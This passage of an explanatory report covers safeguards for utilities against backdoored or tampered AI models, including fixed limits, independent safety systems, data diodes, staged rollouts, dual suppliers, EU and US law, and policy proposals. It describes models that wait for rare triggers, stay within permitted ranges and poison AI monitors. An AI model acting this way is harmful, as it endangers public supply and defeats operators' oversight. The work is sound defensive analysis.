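Several of the recommendations would also limit the damage a tampered model could do. CISA advises dividing the network into zones that can keep running when cut off from the rest, and opening remote access for suppliers only during agreed maintenance periods. Engineering, safety, operations and maintenance staff should all review a change before anyone makes it. Operators should also decide in advance who may disconnect a system and when. For example, a compromised safety network may justify stopping the plant, but a compromised engineering computer that is disconnected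 may not.

Zones can fail too. Someone may connect two networks meant to be separate, or write an access rule that lets too much through, so operators have to keep checking the zones.

The guide describes two ways to monitor a plant for abnormal behaviour. Baseline detection learns from data what is normal, while specification-based detection checks behaviour against written rules, such as a maximum number of pump starts per hour. Attackers can also poison an AI-based monitor, so written rules are the safer way to watch a suspect model, although they miss any behaviour that no one thought to write a rule for.

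### Safeguards that don't depend on trusting the model

The safeguards in the table work in the same way whether a model is honest, faulty or malicious. Each still leaves some harm possible.

| Safeguard | A harm it prevents | A harm it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits in a conventional controller | The model orders ten times the normal chlorine dose | The model orders a permitted dose that is too low for that day's water |
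| Independent safety system | Pressure rises until a vessel bursts | The model keeps pushing the process to its limit, and each safety shutdown interrupts the supply |
| One-way data flow | A tampered model sends commands into the plant | An operator follows the model's false advice |
| Staged rollout | A fault that appears in ordinary operation reaches every site at once | A backdoor waits for a rare storm |
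| Manual operation | Customers lose their supply because staff had to switch the model off | The model does damage before anyone notices |
| Return to an earlier version | A tampered update stays in service | The earlier version has the same backdoor |

Fixed limits work better in combination. Suppose a controller accepts chlorine targets between 0.4 and 2.0 milligrams per litre, and dirty river water needs 1.5 today (all figures are invented). A backdoored model could lower the target to 0.4 and stay within that range. If the controller also limits changes to 0.1 per hour, the drop takes 11 hours, which gives staff time to notice. A separate sensor that measures the chlorine left in the treated water could raise an alarm sooner. Tighter limits reduce the harm a model can do, but they also make it less useful because it is less able to respond to unusual conditions.

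An independent safety system has its own sensors and logic and shuts the process down when a reading reaches a dangerous level. If it shared a sensor with the model, an attacker who falsified that sensor's readings could mislead both. The Triton malware showed that attackers can reach safety controllers, and CISA recommends separating these controllers from the ordinary control system.

The strongest one-way connection is a data diode, a hardware device that lets data travel in only one direction. It suits a model that advises people, but a model outside the diode can't set targets for equipment inside. Software updates still have to enter the plant, often on a memory stick, and the agencies describe such removable media as a significant route of attack.

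CISA suggests a staged rollout, with testing first on test equipment, then on a more realistic setup that includes real hardware, and only then in the working plant. A utility with 50 pumping stations could then continue with two or three of them. This should expose common faults, but it can easily miss a rare trigger. If the trigger is a kind of storm that comes once in ten years on average, a six-month trial has only about a 5% chance of including one.

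Manual operation depends on people who remember how to do it. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI can lose these skills, so a utility might run without the model for one shift a month. These shifts would also show whether enough people are on duty to manage without it.

Returning to an earlier version of a model requires a complete, working copy. CISA recommends making a full backup immediately before and after every change, regularly testing that it can be restored, and keeping licensed copies of the necessary engineering software on site. A utility that rents a model over the internet needs the supplier to keep the old version available. Restoring an earlier version won't repair damage the model has already done, such as flaws that a tampered coding model wrote into the plant's software.

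### Buying from two suppliers

Banerjee and Aarne also suggest buying models from more than one developer and using them to check each other's work. The benefit depends on how independent the models are.

Suppose each of two models has a 1% chance of being compromised (an invented figure). If the causes are independent, the chance that both are compromised is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

Now suppose that half of each model's risk comes from a source they share, such as a data supplier, a software package or an open model from which both developers started. The shared source then has about a 0.5% chance of compromising both at once, and each model has a further 0.5% chance of its own. The chance that both are compromised is approximately

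0.005 + (0.005 × 0.005) ≈ 0.005, or 0.5%.

This is 50 times the independent figure and still half the risk of using a single model. The difference may be larger in practice, because an attacker at a shared source could plant the same trigger in both models. Two unrelated attackers would probably choose different triggers, so their models would rarely give the same wrong answer to the same input. Before paying for a second model, a utility should ask both suppliers where their data, software and original weights came from.

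The water company also needs a rule for when the two models disagree. If it treats an alarm as urgent whenever either model flags it, an attacker has to compromise both models to hide the alarm. Opening a valve might instead require the same output from both models. One compromised model could still raise false alarms under the first rule or block a necessary action under the second. The chance that at least one of the two is compromised is about 2% if the risks are independent, compared with 1% for a single model.

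Two models will sometimes disagree even if neither has been tampered with. If each sorts alarms into urgent and routine with 95% accuracy and their errors are independent, they disagree on 9.5% of alarms, or 475 out of 5,000. Reviewing those at three minutes each would take about 24 hours of staff time.

An operator can also check a model's output with a method that doesn't use AI. In the earlier example of a forecast that was 80 MW too low, a simple formula based on the previous week's load and the temperature might have exposed the error. The formula would usually be less accurate than the model, but it doesn't depend on training data from the supplier, and an engineer can read it.

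### What the law requires

The EU AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained components. These duties fall mainly on the system's provider. The operator must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor its performance.

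The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers the infrastructure uses listed in the Act, and the later one covers AI built into products that already fall under EU product-safety law. Even once the duties apply, a provider could comply and still deliver a model with an undetected backdoor, because the Act requires appropriate measures rather than proof that a model is clean. A demand-forecasting model may also fall outside the high-risk category, because its main purpose is not to protect people or equipment.

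In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require companies to report attacks once its detailed rule takes effect. CISA sent the final rule for White House review on 1 October 2026, and it was still pending on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Companies would generally have 72 hours to report a substantial incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Until the rule takes effect, CISA encourages private operators to report voluntarily. CISA estimated that its 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026), but the final rule could change that number.

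National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) explains that a substantial loss of integrity can count as a reportable incident. A tampered model could therefore qualify. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to the same article. The 72-hour reporting period begins only when the company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, so a utility that mistakes a tampered forecast for an ordinary bad one would have nothing to report. If the utility logs the model's inputs and outputs, an investigator could later check whether the errors followed a pattern.

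### Policy proposals and their cost

Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market incentives alone will produce better defences, and they make four proposals to the US government.

Banerjee and Aarne want expert teams to attack AI developers' systems in organised exercises. Their precedent is a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver, in which a National Security Agency team used only publicly available tools to simulate attacks on infrastructure and military networks, and found the defences inadequate. Intelligence staff would try to break into a developer's systems, while specialist companies would try to poison models on isolated copies of the training systems. The programme would start with one or two volunteers and could become compulsory in its third year for developers with large federal contracts. Banerjee and Aarne admit they don't know how to test poisoning of pretraining data realistically,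 since the poisoning has to survive all the later training.

Their second proposal is a three-level set of voluntary security standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The lowest level would protect against about ten professionals with up to $1 million, and the highest against a state operation with 1,000 people and close to $1 billion. They expect the two higher levels to need more research first.

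Banerjee and Aarne also propose a centre where AI developers, cloud companies and national security agencies would share information about attacks. Legal protection would let competitors exchange details without breaching antitrust law. The White House had already called for a centre serving infrastructure sectors that use AI, and Banerjee and Aarne want to bring in the companies that build the models. They do not list utilities as members, although an operator might be the first to see a backdoor activate.

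The last proposal is for government research programmes on detecting subverted models, securing the systems that train them, and AI control.

The main objection is that such controls slow work and raise costs. Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of the measures they recommend reduce productivity enough to discourage companies from adopting them. They respond by keeping the standards voluntary, calling for research into cheaper tools, and limiting the proposals to the most advanced general-purpose models. This only partly answers the objection, because most of the cheaper tools don't exist yet. The limit also leaves out many companies that make small predictive models for pumps and breakers, and these companies may be the least able to pay for security on their own.

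Delaying an update to check it can also create a security risk, because known flaws stay open in the meantime. CISA acknowledges that operators almost always update industrial systems more slowly than office networks, and recommends a faster procedure for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Costs are also easier to justify if the strictest controls apply only where a model's output moves equipment without a person checking it. A model that summarises inspection reports needs fewer controls, provided nobody later connects it to the systems that operate equipment.
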